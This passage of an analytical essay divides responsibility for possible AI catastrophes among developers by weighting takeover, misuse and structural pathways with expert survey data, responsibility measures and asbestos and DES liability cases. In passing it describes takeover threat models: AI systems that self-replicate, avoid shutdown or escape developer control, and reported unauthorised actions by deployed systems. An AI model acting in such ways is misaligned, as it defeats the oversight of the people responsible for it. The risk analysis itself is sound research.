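The simplest conversion divides each probability by the sum of the three. Misalignment's weight is then 17/(17 + 21 + 16.6), or about 31 per cent. The weight is 38 per cent for weapons and cyberattacks and 30 per cent for competitive dynamics.

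This leaves out power centralisation, which the experts considered more likely to be catastrophic than misalignment. It doesn't clearly belong to one pathway, because a coup by the head of an AI company would be misuse, while a market that gradually made a few companies dominant would be structural. Counting it as a fourth category lowers misalignment's weight to 23 per cent, even though the experts' answers are the same.

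The dangerous capabilities category is even harder to place. The Delphi definition includes deception, weapons development and self-proliferation, and covers harm caused by malicious people, misaligned systems or technical failure. The researchers acknowledge that an AI system that helps someone make a bioweapon plausibly belongs both here and under weapons and cyberattacks.

| How the categories are drawn | Takeover | Misuse | Structural risk | Power centralisation |
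|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, weapons and cyberattacks, competitive dynamics | 31% | 38% | 30% | left out |
| Power centralisation added as a fourth category | 23% | 29% | 23% | 25% |
| Governance failure (about 14%) added to structural risk | 25% | 31% | 45% | left out |
| Dangerous capabilities added to takeover | 51% | 28% | 22% | left out |
| Dangerous capabilities added to misuse | 22% | 56% | 22% | left out |

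The weight of takeover ranges from 22 to 51 per cent in this table. If the categories in the first row were correct and the other two probabilities moved together to the ends of their confidence intervals, it would range only from 26 to 39 per cent.

The sums in the table also count some catastrophes twice, since a takeover by a system its developer had rushed could count under both competitive dynamics and misalignment. One expert called competition "upstream" of many other risks. Another thought that interactions among many AI systems mostly make other risks worse and are hardly a risk of their own.

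Other categories contain cases in which responsibility is divided very differently. The weapons and cyberattacks category ranges from national programmes for autonomous weapons to individuals misusing ordinary AI tools. A state with a weapons programme is the user and either develops the weapons itself or hires the developer, whereas the developer of an ordinary tool may not have known who the attacker was. One expert explained a rating for dangerous capabilities by citing casualties from AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine, which are caused by armies using weapons as intended. We can therefore infer little from the 21 per cent figures about how often a terrorist with a chatbot would be to blame.

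Even with perfect categories, these figures would not be true weights, which require each person to compare the pathways with one another. Each figure comes from a different group of people because the experts rated only the risks they knew about, and the researchers warn that people may be especially worried about their own field. The study came closest to a true comparison when all the experts, whatever their expertise, chose the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by power centralisation (23.5 per cent), disinformation (22.1 per cent), and loss of consensus reality and dangerous capabilities (21.6 per cent each). Misalignment and competitive dynamics were not in the top five. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among the concerns but twentieth for severity.

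The researchers also did not ask how likely it was that at least one of the catastrophes would happen. They think the outcomes are probably correlated, since a world with careless developers and weak regulators would be at greater risk from every pathway. The table adds the probabilities, which treats the catastrophes as though only one of them could happen.

Mitigations seem to matter more for races than for the other pathways. In the first row of the table, using the probabilities with mitigations would raise the weight of misuse from 38 to 43 per cent and lower the weight of structural risk from 30 to 25. Takeover would stay at about a third. If this is right, deliberate attackers would account for a larger share of the risk that remains after a modest effort by governments and companies. But the researchers deliberately left the package of mitigations vague, so each expert may have imagined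 a different one. They also cannot tell whether the experts thought races were easier to fix than other risks.

### Who the Delphi experts thought should act

On the Delphi study's scale of responsibility, where 5 means primarily responsible, developers of general-purpose AI had a median rating of 4 or 5 for nearly all 24 risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies had similar ratings. AI users and the people affected by AI mostly had ratings of 2 or 3, though they were the most vulnerable to harm.

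These ratings barely depend on the pathway. The same two groups rank highest whether the danger is a misaligned system, a cyberattack or growing inequality. A developer's causal share, by contrast, can range from 5 per cent for an attack that any of four models would have enabled to 100 per cent for a takeover that no other company's system could have carried out.

The difference arises mainly because the experts were judging the duty to address a risk. The researchers defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, so causation played a part. But the experts gave one rating for all three, and the researchers acknowledge that the ratings can't be separated into who should act, who could act and whose action would make the difference. A developer could contribute little to a harm and still score 5 because it has the best means of preventing it.

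The experts' comments explain why developers score so highly even for misuse. One pointed out that developers choose a model's design and default settings, which affect everything that happens later. Another compared AI to social media, where individuals are responsible for spreading false information but the platforms are the best place to intervene. An expert on misalignment wrote that only governments could efficiently defuse a race, particularly an international one.

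One of the dissenting experts argued, on discrimination, that users should be held more responsible than general-purpose developers, because a general-purpose tool that could do no harm would be useless. If knife makers were held responsible for every stabbing, they would make blunt knives. The comparison is less persuasive for a model that could help with a pathogen, because a developer can remove that ability and keep most of the model's usefulness.

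The researchers think disagreements about who is vulnerable are largely factual, while disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, so more data would not settle them. They also warn that when many actors share responsibility, nobody may take it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, adds that voluntary action by developers is not enough because of competition.

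Readers can therefore rely on these ratings to judge who should act without settling how likely each pathway is, but those likelihoods matter much more for dividing up causal contribution.

### How the definition of catastrophe changes the answer

The Delphi study's threshold for catastrophe is low by the standards of people who worry about human extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defined catastrophe with a much higher threshold, the death within five years of more than 10 per cent of the people alive at the start of the period (more than 800 million people today). Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute surveyed AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with a record of unusually accurate predictions.

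The institute asked for separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030.

| Median expert's probability of an AI-related catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
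| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

Even with rapid progress, the probability by 2030 is about a twentieth of what the Delphi experts gave for weapons and cyberattacks alone. Much of the gap must come from the surveys' different definitions, since an attack that cost $100 billion and killed nobody would count in one survey but not the other.

The institute also asked about a much smaller event, in which AI kills at least 50 people or causes at least $100 billion in damage. The median expert put the chance of this happening by 2050 at 62 per cent, the median superforecaster at 70 per cent and the public at 35 per cent. If such an event happens, the experts thought there was a one in four chance it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two expert medians gives a rough estimate of 16 per cent by 2031. That is lower than the 21 per cent the Delphi experts gave to weapons and cyberattacks by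 2030, even though the institute's event requires far fewer deaths.

The Delphi study's wider definition, which includes intangible harms, explains some of this difference, but its experts were probably also more worried. Some had nominated themselves, and only 163 of the 826 people whom the researchers invited directly or through colleagues completed the survey. The researchers accept that volunteers for a survey on AI risk may be unusually concerned about it. They also note that specialists tend to give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than superforecasters do.

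The death threshold affects the weight of each pathway as well as the total risk. For the smaller event, forecasters most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors in critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Transport accidents and the deliberate use of AI as a weapon ranked lower. An infrastructure error is a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense and doesn't belong to any of the three pathways. At this threshold, the party most likely to be responsible might be a power company that installed an unreliable system. Such errors would matter much less at the threshold of 800 million deaths, since few of them could kill so many people.

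A definition based on deaths also excludes much of what people fear from gradual loss of control. If AI progress is rapid, the institute's median expert sees a roughly 25 per cent chance that at least two of the eight democracies among the world's ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. A permanent authoritarian order would be catastrophic by the Delphi definition, but by the institute's definition only if it killed a tenth of the population. Someone who weights the pathways using a forecast of deaths therefore gives this kind of structural harm a weight of zero.

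A financial threshold, by contrast, can make a catastrophe from misuse seem more likely. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025, about twice the 2022 figure. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert expects $70 billion in losses in 2031 and sees a one in four chance of at least $93 billion. If progress is slow, the median forecast is $46 billion. The Delphi researchers raised their financial threshold for catastrophe from $10 billion to $100 billion because some harms already cost more than $10 billion a year. Even at the new level, an expert could reach the threshold by adding up many ordinary crimes rather than imagining one large disaster.

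Experts also disagree about which catastrophes to attribute to AI. The median expert in the institute's survey attributed about two thirds of all global catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30 per cent if it is slow. Those who gave higher figures thought AI was becoming so involved in every other danger that they could hardly imagine a catastrophe without it. On that view, a pandemic engineered with minor help from a chatbot would count as an AI catastrophe. Including such cases would give misuse more weight but the developer a smaller share of each case.

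Other surveys measure whether people find the risk acceptable. In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, 61 per cent of the American national security professionals surveyed put the probability of an AI-induced catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate to keep the United States ahead in AI. Mariami Tkeshelashvili reports in the institute's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* that over half said the same, by their own standards, of the risk that humans lose control of AI. These results cannot be converted into probabilities, because a respondent who tolerates 1 per cent and one who tolerates 20 per cent could give the same answer.

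### What AI safety researchers have said

A 2021 survey came closest to collecting pathway weights. Of the 135 AI safety and governance researchers who received it, 75 replied. They assumed that AI had caused an existential catastrophe, one that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects, and divided 100 per cent among five scenarios and an "other" category.

On average, the experts gave 16 per cent to a superintelligent system that quickly seizes control and 16 per cent to Christiano's scenario in which AI systems come to seek influence. They gave 18 per cent to another of his scenarios, in which people slowly lose control because AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people want. War and misuse together received 26 per cent, and other scenarios 25 per cent.

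Takeover therefore has a weight of 50 per cent if the first three scenarios all count as takeover, and 32 per cent if the slow loss of control counts as structural risk instead. Asking for weights directly avoids the Delphi study's problem of comparing different groups, but the result still depends on where one draws the line between takeover and structural risk.

The researchers also disagreed strongly, which the averages don't show. For every scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, and 77 per cent of researchers gave at least one scenario 5 per cent or less. Their confidence in these answers was low, with a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6. Since entering the field, 69 per cent had lowered their probability for the scenario in which a superintelligent system quickly seizes control.

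This survey defined catastrophe unusually widely, as any existential catastrophe that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. Taken literally, the definition includes a nuclear war that a well-designed AI system would have prevented if anyone had built it. The organisers meant to include such cases but thought most respondents had probably not considered them.

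In February 2026, a survey before a meeting of leaders in the field asked how likely humanity was to go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The 59 people who let the organisers publish their answers gave a median probability of 25 per cent and a mean of 34 per cent, with individual answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. The question covered every cause and did not divide the risk by pathway.

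The same people did say where they wanted more work, which gives a hint of their views on the pathways. On a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more), work on the danger of people using AI to seize power averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 wanted more or much more of it. Work on takeover by misaligned AI averaged −0.14. Those who expected AI to be able to do more than 90 per cent of jobs by 2032 leaned towards more work on misalignment, while those who expected it later leaned clearly towards less.

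These preferences are a poor guide to probabilities. A danger can deserve more work because few people are working on it, and one respondent said they had answered mainly on that basis. One critic pointed out that guests had been selected partly for their agreement with a particular set of ideas, and that several widely read papers circulated at the meeting had argued for more work on human seizures of power. The organisers replied that many people had probably answered before reading the papers. The results don't show that AI safety researchers in general think misuse has become more likely than takeover since 2021.

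### Why careful forecasters disagree

The largest disagreements concern the total probability of catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament, published in July 2023, that found large differences between specialists and superforecasters about the main risks to humanity. For a follow-up in April and May 2023, it recruited 11 specialists who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were specialists. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried participant 31.

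The worried group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25 to 20 per cent, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

Two people who differ this much about the total can still agree on the pathway weights. If both thought takeover would account for a third of catastrophes, they would assign the leading developer the same share of the risk but very different expected contributions. Whether they agree on the weights depends on why they disagree about the total, and the institute found four main reasons.

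The first was how long AI would take to far surpass humans in every relevant area. The sceptics' median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 for the worried group. The second was how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction. Doubts about this reduce the probability of takeover much more than that of misuse. If someone accepted the Delphi figures for weapons and races but thought misalignment a tenth as likely, they would give takeover a weight of 4 per cent instead of 31.

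The third was whether killing every human would remain difficult even for an advanced AI system. The answer affects the likelihood of every sudden route to extinction, including a pathogen released by terrorists, but has little bearing on whether people could gradually lose power without dying. The fourth was how well society would respond to danger. Someone who expects a good response would probably give less weight to pathways that leave people time to notice them, although gradual loss of control might never give a clear warning.

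The two groups' estimates were much closer for a longer period and a wider range of harms. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. The sceptics spread their probability across the centuries, while the worried group put most of theirs before 2100. The sceptics' timetable seems to fit gradual change better than a sudden takeover, but the institute left for later research which scenarios mattered most to each group.

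These differences reflected two ways of thinking about the future. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, while the worried group started from the extinctions that followed the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as the loss of many large mammals after humans reached most of the continents. The worried group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps. A commenter on the institute's summary wondered whether it trusted such arguments in general or only about AI, in which case it might be defending an idea it was attached to. Another replied, in effect, that anyone predicting something unprecedented has to rely on theory, because the historical record supports the opposite prediction.

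Experts may also disagree because they have different ideas of what "advanced AI" means. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, defined artificial general intelligence for a survey as AI that does scientific and technical research better than the best human scientists. The institute's follow-up asked about AI that outperforms humans in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant fields. A system that was excellent at research but useless at most jobs could design a weapon or improve its own successors, but it could not replace the workforce, and people's political influence depends partly on their work. People who imagine the first kind of system will probably give more weight to takeover and misuse, while those who imagine the second will probably give more weight to gradual loss of control.

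### Evidence that could change the weights

New evidence changes the pathway weights only if it changes the probability of some pathways by a larger factor than others. In the institute's 2026 survey, the median expert's probability of catastrophe by 2100 was 2 per cent assuming slow AI progress and 10 per cent assuming rapid progress. If that fivefold increase applied equally to every pathway, the weights would stay the same.

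Demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would be most directly relevant to takeover. One of the best tests the follow-up participants found was whether METR, which evaluates AI systems, or a similar group would report by 2030 that an AI system could do things like copy itself without help and avoid being shut down. The sceptics said real demonstrations would persuade them more than theory, and the worried group would be reassured if years passed without any. But even the METR test would be expected to close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point.

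The Delphi study and the institute's forecasts predate the unauthorised actions that AI companies began to acknowledge in July 2026. These actions should somewhat raise estimates of the probability of takeover, especially among people who had doubted that systems would act outside their authority at all, but they fall well short of the power-seeking that would most change sceptics' estimates.

Evidence about misuse can also bear on takeover, so its effect on the weights is often ambiguous. A laboratory trial that gave some novices an AI assistant and others only the internet would measure an obstacle to making biological weapons that has little to do with takeover. Tests of hacking ability bear on both misuse and takeover, because a misaligned system trying to escape its developer's control would need many of the same skills as a criminal. If such tests led someone to double the Delphi figure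 for weapons and cyberattacks and change nothing else, the weight of takeover would fall from 31 to 22 per cent. If they also led that person to raise the figure for misalignment by half, the weight would be 30 per cent. OpenAI's decision to rate Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity is evidence of this kind, and it probably raises the estimate of total risk more than it changes the weights.

The most useful evidence about structural risk would be whether institutions respond in time. The median expert and the median superforecaster in the institute's survey each gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension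 did not meet the institute's criterion, because Anthropic had already released the models, but it suggested that a government could act quickly against a particular company.

It is weaker evidence that governments could stop a race or a gradual loss of control. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to prompt protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, the remaining risk would come mostly from catastrophes without such a warning, which could be a sudden takeover or a loss of influence so gradual that no single event prompts a response.

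## Weighting each developer's share by the probability of each pathway

Anyone who has a set of pathway weights, however rough, can use them to average a developer's conditional shares into an overall share. If $s_{i,p}$ is actor *i*'s share of a catastrophe that comes by pathway *p*, and $w_p$ is the weight of that pathway, the actor's overall share is

$$S_i=\sum_p w_p\,s_{i,p}.$$

The weights sum to one, and so do the shares within each pathway, so the overall shares also sum to one.

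### Averaging responsibility over what might happen

Chockler and Halpern use the same kind of average in their degree of blame, which weights an agent's degree of responsibility in each possible situation by the probability the agent gives that situation. In their example, only one of the ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live round, so each bears a blame of 1/10. If one of them thought he had a 30 per cent chance of having the live round, his blame would be 0.3.

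The agent may be uncertain about the facts, such as whether a particular system is misaligned, or about how the world works, such as whether misaligned systems usually seek power. Uncertainty about AI pathways includes both kinds.

One of Halpern's examples shows that an average of degrees of responsibility is not a share of a whole. Someone considers three explanations of a forest fire equally likely: lightning started it alone; lightning struck and an arsonist dropped a match, and either would have been enough; or the fire needed both the lightning and the match, and both occurred.

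| Explanation | Lightning's degree of responsibility | Match's degree of responsibility | Lightning's Shapley value | Match's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightning alone | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Both happened, either was enough | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Both happened, the fire needed both | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Average | 5/6 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

Halpern gives the match a blame of 1/2, and the same calculation gives the lightning 5/6, so the two add up to 4/3. The Shapley values sum to one in every row, so their averages do too.

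*A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation* (Baier, Funke and Majumdar, 2021) proposes this second kind of average. The paper models events as a game in which a player called Nature makes the chance moves. For this average, Nature first picks the situation, and each player's responsibility is the average of its Shapley values across the resulting branches. The paper mentions the idea briefly without developing it, but the idea is the weighted-share formula with pathways as the branches.

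Their analysis of the marksmen also shows when an expected share is the right figure. Before anyone fires, each marksman has a responsibility of 1/10, because only all ten acting together could be certain of sparing the prisoner. After the prisoner dies, the man who had the live round bears all the causal responsibility. A developer's expected share is like the 1/10. It can help a government decide whom to supervise or charge before any catastrophe, but the conditional share for the actual pathway would replace it if a catastrophe happened and investigators established that pathway.

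Baier and colleagues designed their responsibility values to compare players within one game, and they warn against comparing the values across different games or different ways the same game could go. Averaging over pathways makes that kind of comparison, because it counts a tenth of the responsibility for a takeover the same as a tenth of the responsibility for a terrorist attack. That is reasonable only if the two catastrophes would be about equally bad.

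### An example with four actors

The figures in the next table are illustrative. The actors are the leading developer, a follower, a developer that publishes its models' weights, and everyone else, including attackers, deployers and governments. The last three columns give each actor's overall share under three sets of weights, listed in the order takeover, misuse and structural risk.

| Actor | If takeover | If misuse | If structural risk | Weights 70/20/10 | Weights 20/60/20 | Weights 10/20/70 |
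|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | 80% | 15% | 15% | 60.5% | 28% | 21.5% |
| Follower | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| Open-weight developer | 5% | 30% | 10% | 10.5% | 21% | 13.5% |
| Everyone else | 0% | 40% | 60% | 14% | 36% | 50% |

The leader's 60.5 per cent, for example, is 0.7 × 80 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.1 × 15. The conditional shares are invented, but some of them match earlier calculations. The leader had 80 per cent of the responsibility for a takeover when its one follower would have created a 4 per cent risk in the leader's absence. The 40 per cent for everyone else under misuse is roughly what the formula for several attackers gives with three capable models and four or five potential attackers.

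The leader's share is almost three times as large under the first set of weights as under the third, while the follower's is the same under all of them. The dispute about pathways therefore matters only for actors whose conditional shares differ by pathway.

The leader's share is also unaffected by how the weight not given to takeover is divided between misuse and structural risk, because it has the same share under both. Its overall share is 15 per cent plus 65 per cent of the takeover weight. The division does affect the open-weight developer, whose share is three times as large under misuse as under structural risk. The conversions of the Delphi survey gave takeover a weight between 22 and 51 per cent, which would put the leader's share between 29 and 48 per cent.

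The conditional shares are also uncertain, and this matters more for pathways with larger weights. Suppose the follower would have created an 8 per cent risk without the leader, so the leader has 60 per cent of the responsibility for a takeover instead of 80. The leader's overall share then falls by 14 percentage points if takeover has a weight of 70 per cent, but by only 2 if it has a weight of 10. Someone who thinks takeover unlikely therefore doesn't need to settle how much risk the follower would have created.

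If some catastrophes would be worse than others, each pathway's weight should also reflect its severity. Under the 20/60/20 weights, the leader has 28 per cent of the responsibility. If a takeover would do five times as much harm as either of the other two catastrophes, the leader's share of responsibility for the expected harm would be 51 per cent. People who care mainly about extinction will therefore tend to attribute more responsibility to the leader than people who care about every large disaster, even if they agree on the probabilities.

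Catastrophes with mixed causes need their own row. In the earlier example of a race that led one company to cut its testing short, the developer of the misaligned system had 7.6 of the 10 points of risk. Someone using the formula could add "takeover after a race" as a fourth pathway with that division, which avoids having to classify such a case as either a takeover or structural. Every catastrophe must still belong to exactly one pathway, or the formula will count some of them twice.

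### A falling share and a rising contribution

An actor's share is a proportion of the total risk, so it can fall because other risks have grown. Suppose that takeover is the only risk, that its probability is 5 per cent, and that the leader's share of it is 80 per cent. The leader's expected contribution is then 4 percentage points. If a 10 per cent risk of misuse is added and the conditional shares don't change, the leader still contributes 4 points through takeover, but its share of the total risk falls if its share of the misuse risk is below 80 per cent.

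| Actor | Points from takeover alone | Share | Points from takeover and misuse | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | 4 | 80% | 5.5 | 37% |
| Follower | 0.75 | 15% | 2.25 | 15% |
| Open-weight developer | 0.25 | 5% | 3.25 | 22% |
| Everyone else | 0 | 0% | 4 | 27% |
| Total | 5 | 100% | 15 | 100% |

The leader now creates more risk than before, but its share has fallen by more than half. If governments then found a way to prevent misuse entirely, its share would return to 80 per cent even though its expected contribution would have fallen. A regulator that used these shares to decide how closely to supervise each company would supervise the leader less as it became more dangerous.

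Shares are right for dividing a fixed amount, such as the cost of an insurance fund that all the companies must pay for. Expected contributions are better for deciding whether a company's products are worth the danger, or for charging it for each point of risk it creates. Chockler and Halpern's average is closer to an expected contribution, since an agent's degree of responsibility is zero in any situation where the harm doesn't happen. The marksmen are certain that the prisoner will die, so their shares equal their expected contributions.

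The total of 15 per cent is correct only if the two catastrophes cannot both happen. If they were independent, there would be a small chance of both, and the probability of at least one would be 14.5 per cent.

### When pathways trade off against each other

Adding up contributions pathway by pathway seems harmless, and a result by Mu and Najib would justify it. They claim that if two outcomes cannot both happen, and it is possible to avoid them, an agent's responsibility for "one or the other" is the sum of its responsibilities for each. They calculate Shapley values by assuming that the actors outside a group do whatever makes the bad outcome least likely.

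The proof mistakenly assumes that the lowest achievable value of two risks together is no more than the sum of their separate lowest values. In fact it is at least that sum, and it can be higher because the conduct that minimises one risk may increase the other. Adding is safe if the same conduct by the other actors would minimise both risks, but otherwise it can give the wrong answer.

Suppose a developer builds a powerful system, and a government chooses between keeping it in one closely guarded project and sharing it with many organisations. If the developer had not built the system, there would be no risk.

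| Government's choice | Takeover | Misuse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrate the system | 6% | 1% | 7% |
| Spread the system | 2% | 5% | 7% |

The government spreads the system. When takeover is considered alone, the developer is assigned 2 percentage points of risk and the government none, because spreading the system was the safer option against takeover. When misuse is considered alone, the government is assigned 2 points and the developer 3, because the government's choice raised the risk from 1 to 5 per cent. Across both pathways, the developer has 5 points and the government 2. But the government's choice made no difference to the total risk, and a single calculation for both outcomes assigns all 7 points to the developer. The separate calculations count the added misuse risk against the government but leave out the reduction in takeover risk.

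This problem arises for any decision that lowers the risk from one pathway but raises it from another, such as publishing a model's weights, sharing access to advanced systems to prevent a coup, or slowing one country's companies when another country's would catch up. For these decisions, it is better to calculate Shapley values for the total risk. More thorough testing would probably reduce the risk of both takeover and misuse, so adding across pathways is safe in that case.

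### Combining experts who disagree

The experts disagree, so getting a single set of figures means combining their answers. The order of the calculation can change the result a lot. Suppose expert A thinks a takeover is fairly likely and misuse much less likely, while expert B thinks both are unlikely but misuse is the greater danger. The leader's conditional shares are still 80 per cent for takeover and 15 per cent for misuse.

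| | Takeover | Misuse | Leader's expected contribution | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 10% | 0.5% | 8.1 points | 77% |
| Expert B | 0.1% | 1% | 0.2 points | 21% |
| Average of the two shares | | | | 49% |
| Average of the probabilities, then the share | 5.05% | 0.75% | 4.2 points | 72% |

Averaging the shares gives each expert equal weight. Averaging the probabilities first gives a result close to A's, because A's estimates account for about nine tenths of the combined risk. A puts the probability of a catastrophe at 10.5 per cent, and B puts it at 1.1 per cent.

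There is a good argument for this, although it looks unfair to B. Suppose someone starts out thinking that A and B are equally likely to be right. A thought a catastrophe nearly ten times as likely as B did, so if one happens, the probability that A was right rises from 50 to about 91 per cent. Pathway weights already assume that a catastrophe happens, which is unlikely if B is right, so the calculation that gives 72 per cent is the one that fits them.

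But averaging the probabilities first makes the result depend heavily on how alarmed A is, and A may be overconfident. If A's probabilities were ten times too high, and the true figures were 1 per cent for takeover and 0.05 per cent for misuse, this method would give the leader 48 per cent instead of 72. The average of the two shares would still be 49 per cent, because A's view of the relative danger of the two pathways hasn't changed. In the Forecasting Research Institute's follow-up study, the worried group's median probability of catastrophe was more than a hundred times the sceptics'. Averaging those probabilities would give the sceptics' view of the pathways less than 1 per cent of the weight.

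One compromise is the geometric mean of the two experts' probabilities (the square root of their product), which reduces the influence of a single high figure. For A and B it gives about 1 per cent for takeover and 0.7 per cent for misuse, which makes the leader's share 53 per cent. No method of averaging is neutral, and the choice of method may matter as much as the experts' opinions, so a report that gives a developer's share without describing the method is incomplete.

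The order does not affect the leader's expected contribution. The average of 8.1 points and 0.2 points is 4.2 (before rounding), the same as the averaged probabilities give. A regulator that needs only expected contributions can therefore ignore this dispute, although A's figure still accounts for nearly all of the average. The order also does not affect the share if the experts agree on the pathway weights and disagree only about the total.

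### Whose probabilities count

An actor that calculates its share from its own beliefs can reduce that share by favouring some pathways over others. In the four-actor example, the leader could cut its share from 60.5 per cent to 21.5 per cent by arguing that a race is the main danger. The open-weight developer would gain from emphasising takeover, where its share is 5 per cent, over misuse, where it is 30 per cent. If each actor used whichever of the three sets of weights gave it the smallest share, the four shares would sum to 61 per cent, leaving 39 per cent unassigned.

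This can happen without anyone lying, because a company's staff might find the pathways that involve other people more convincing. Under Chockler and Halpern's definition, a marksman who mistakenly rules out having the live round bears no blame according to his own beliefs, even if he killed the prisoner. The same is true of a company that is wrongly certain its system is aligned.

Publishing the estimates would at least expose them to criticism. A commenter on the post *Labs should be explicit about why they are building AGI* suggested that each laboratory state its view of the risk on its website. The commenter's template, which uses invented numbers, gives the leadership's probability that AI will kill more than a billion people, the probability that the laboratory's own AI will do so within five years, and separate figures for takeover and for help with terrorism. With conditional shares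 and a common period, figures like these would be enough to calculate a laboratory's share and its expected contribution.

One reply predicted that a company that did this alone would lose customers and attract regulators, while a rival that dismissed the danger would avoid both. Another pointed out that chief executives had already given high estimates in interviews without much apparent harm to their businesses. Even so, a company that expected its figures to affect its fees or liability would have a much stronger reason to choose them carefully than an executive answering an interviewer.

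Halpern has a better answer, that the probabilities need not be the agent's own. They might come from a source that everyone accepts, such as a coin toss, or from statistics. Where they represent beliefs, he distinguishes what the agent believed before acting, what it should have believed if it had made the effort to get the relevant information, and what it believes afterwards. He notes that legal theories have used all three. He thinks the agent's actual beliefs matter for judging intent, while the beliefs it should have had may be more appropriate for liability.

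There is no agreed source or set of statistics for the probability of each AI pathway, so the most useful standard is what a developer should have believed. Under this standard, a company could not lower its share by avoiding tests that might show its system was dangerous. The standard also reduces the need to find out what the company really thought. Halpern observes that companies often hide what they knew, for instance by deleting emails.

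The standard rules out careless beliefs, but it can't produce a single set of weights, because people who have studied the evidence carefully still disagree. A leader whose share could reasonably be anywhere between 29 and 48 per cent would presumably report 29, and it would be hard to prove that it should have believed anything else. The standard will work best if someone without a stake in the result sets the same weights for every developer. That person would still have to choose how to combine the experts' views.

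Beliefs formed after a catastrophe would reflect evidence about what happened. Halpern recommends that an agent use the beliefs held beforehand to decide what to do, and that the later ones be used to judge blame once the result is known. Once the marksmen learn who had the live round, each one's blame is either 1 or 0. After an AI catastrophe, the evidence might remain incomplete. If investigators thought there was a 60 per cent chance that a system had seized control by itself and a 40 per cent chance that someone had secretly directed it, they could use those figures as weights. The leader's share would then be 54 per cent on the illustrative numbers, which assume that an outsider, not the leader's own staff, was behind the misuse.

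### Courts that divided liability by risk

Courts have faced a simpler version of this problem when victims could show that several defendants had acted wrongly but not which of them had caused the injury. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the plaintiffs were women whose mothers had taken DES, a synthetic hormone, during pregnancy. Many companies had made the drug, and a generation later the women couldn't identify which one's product had injured them. The Supreme Court of California ruled, by four votes to three, that manufacturers could be held liable in proportion to their market share.

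Justice Richardson, dissenting in the Supreme Court of California, objected that the plaintiffs would receive substantial damages without proof that any defendant had caused, or even probably caused, their injuries. The majority had moved the burden of proof to the manufacturers, but he thought the manufacturers were no more able to disprove causation than the plaintiffs were to prove it. A developer could make a similar complaint about an expected share. Under the 20/60/20 weights, more than half of the leader's 28 per cent comes from takeover, and charging the leader for that part would be odd if everyone knew the catastrophe resulted from misuse. The complaint is weaker if nobody can establish the pathway, and it has little force against a fee that every company pays in advance for the risk it creates.

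Many people with mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos usually causes, had worked for several employers who wrongfully exposed them to asbestos. In *Fairchild* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, decided that such a worker could sue any of those employers without proving which exposure had caused the disease. These cases are close to the firing squad if a single fibre causes the cancer, as doctors once thought possible. The UK Supreme Court has since noted that different fibres may contribute to a series of as many as six or seven genetic changes, which would make the disease more like a harm that several actors produce together.

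*Fairchild* left open how much each employer had to pay, which the House of Lords decided in *Barker v Corus (UK) Ltd* (2006). As the law firm CMS's *House of Lords judgment on proportionate damages for asbestos claims* explains, four of the five judges held that each employer at fault should pay only in proportion to its contribution to the risk. Kramer (2006), in *Barker v Corus*, interprets Lord Hoffmann's judgment as treating the creation of the risk as the harm, provided that the worker developed the disease. Unlike a cancer, a risk can be divided, so each employer could be liable for its own part. Lord Rodger, the only judge to disagree about apportionment, thought this was inconsistent with *Fairchild*.

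On this interpretation, Lord Hoffmann's reasoning fits an expected share well. An employer's share depends on the danger it created, whether or not its fibre was the fatal one, just as a developer's expected share depends on the risk it created, whichever pathway the catastrophe took.

Under this rule, victims lost the share of damages owed by any employer that had gone bankrupt. Parliament reversed it for mesothelioma later in 2006, in section 3 of the Compensation Act. As the UK Supreme Court summarises the present rule, everyone who wrongfully exposed the victim to a significant quantity of asbestos dust, and so materially increased the risk, is jointly and severally liable for the full amount. PastPaperHero's *Barker v Corus UK Ltd*, a guide for law students, reports that a 2016 appeal decision confirmed that proportionate liability still applies to other asbestos diseases.

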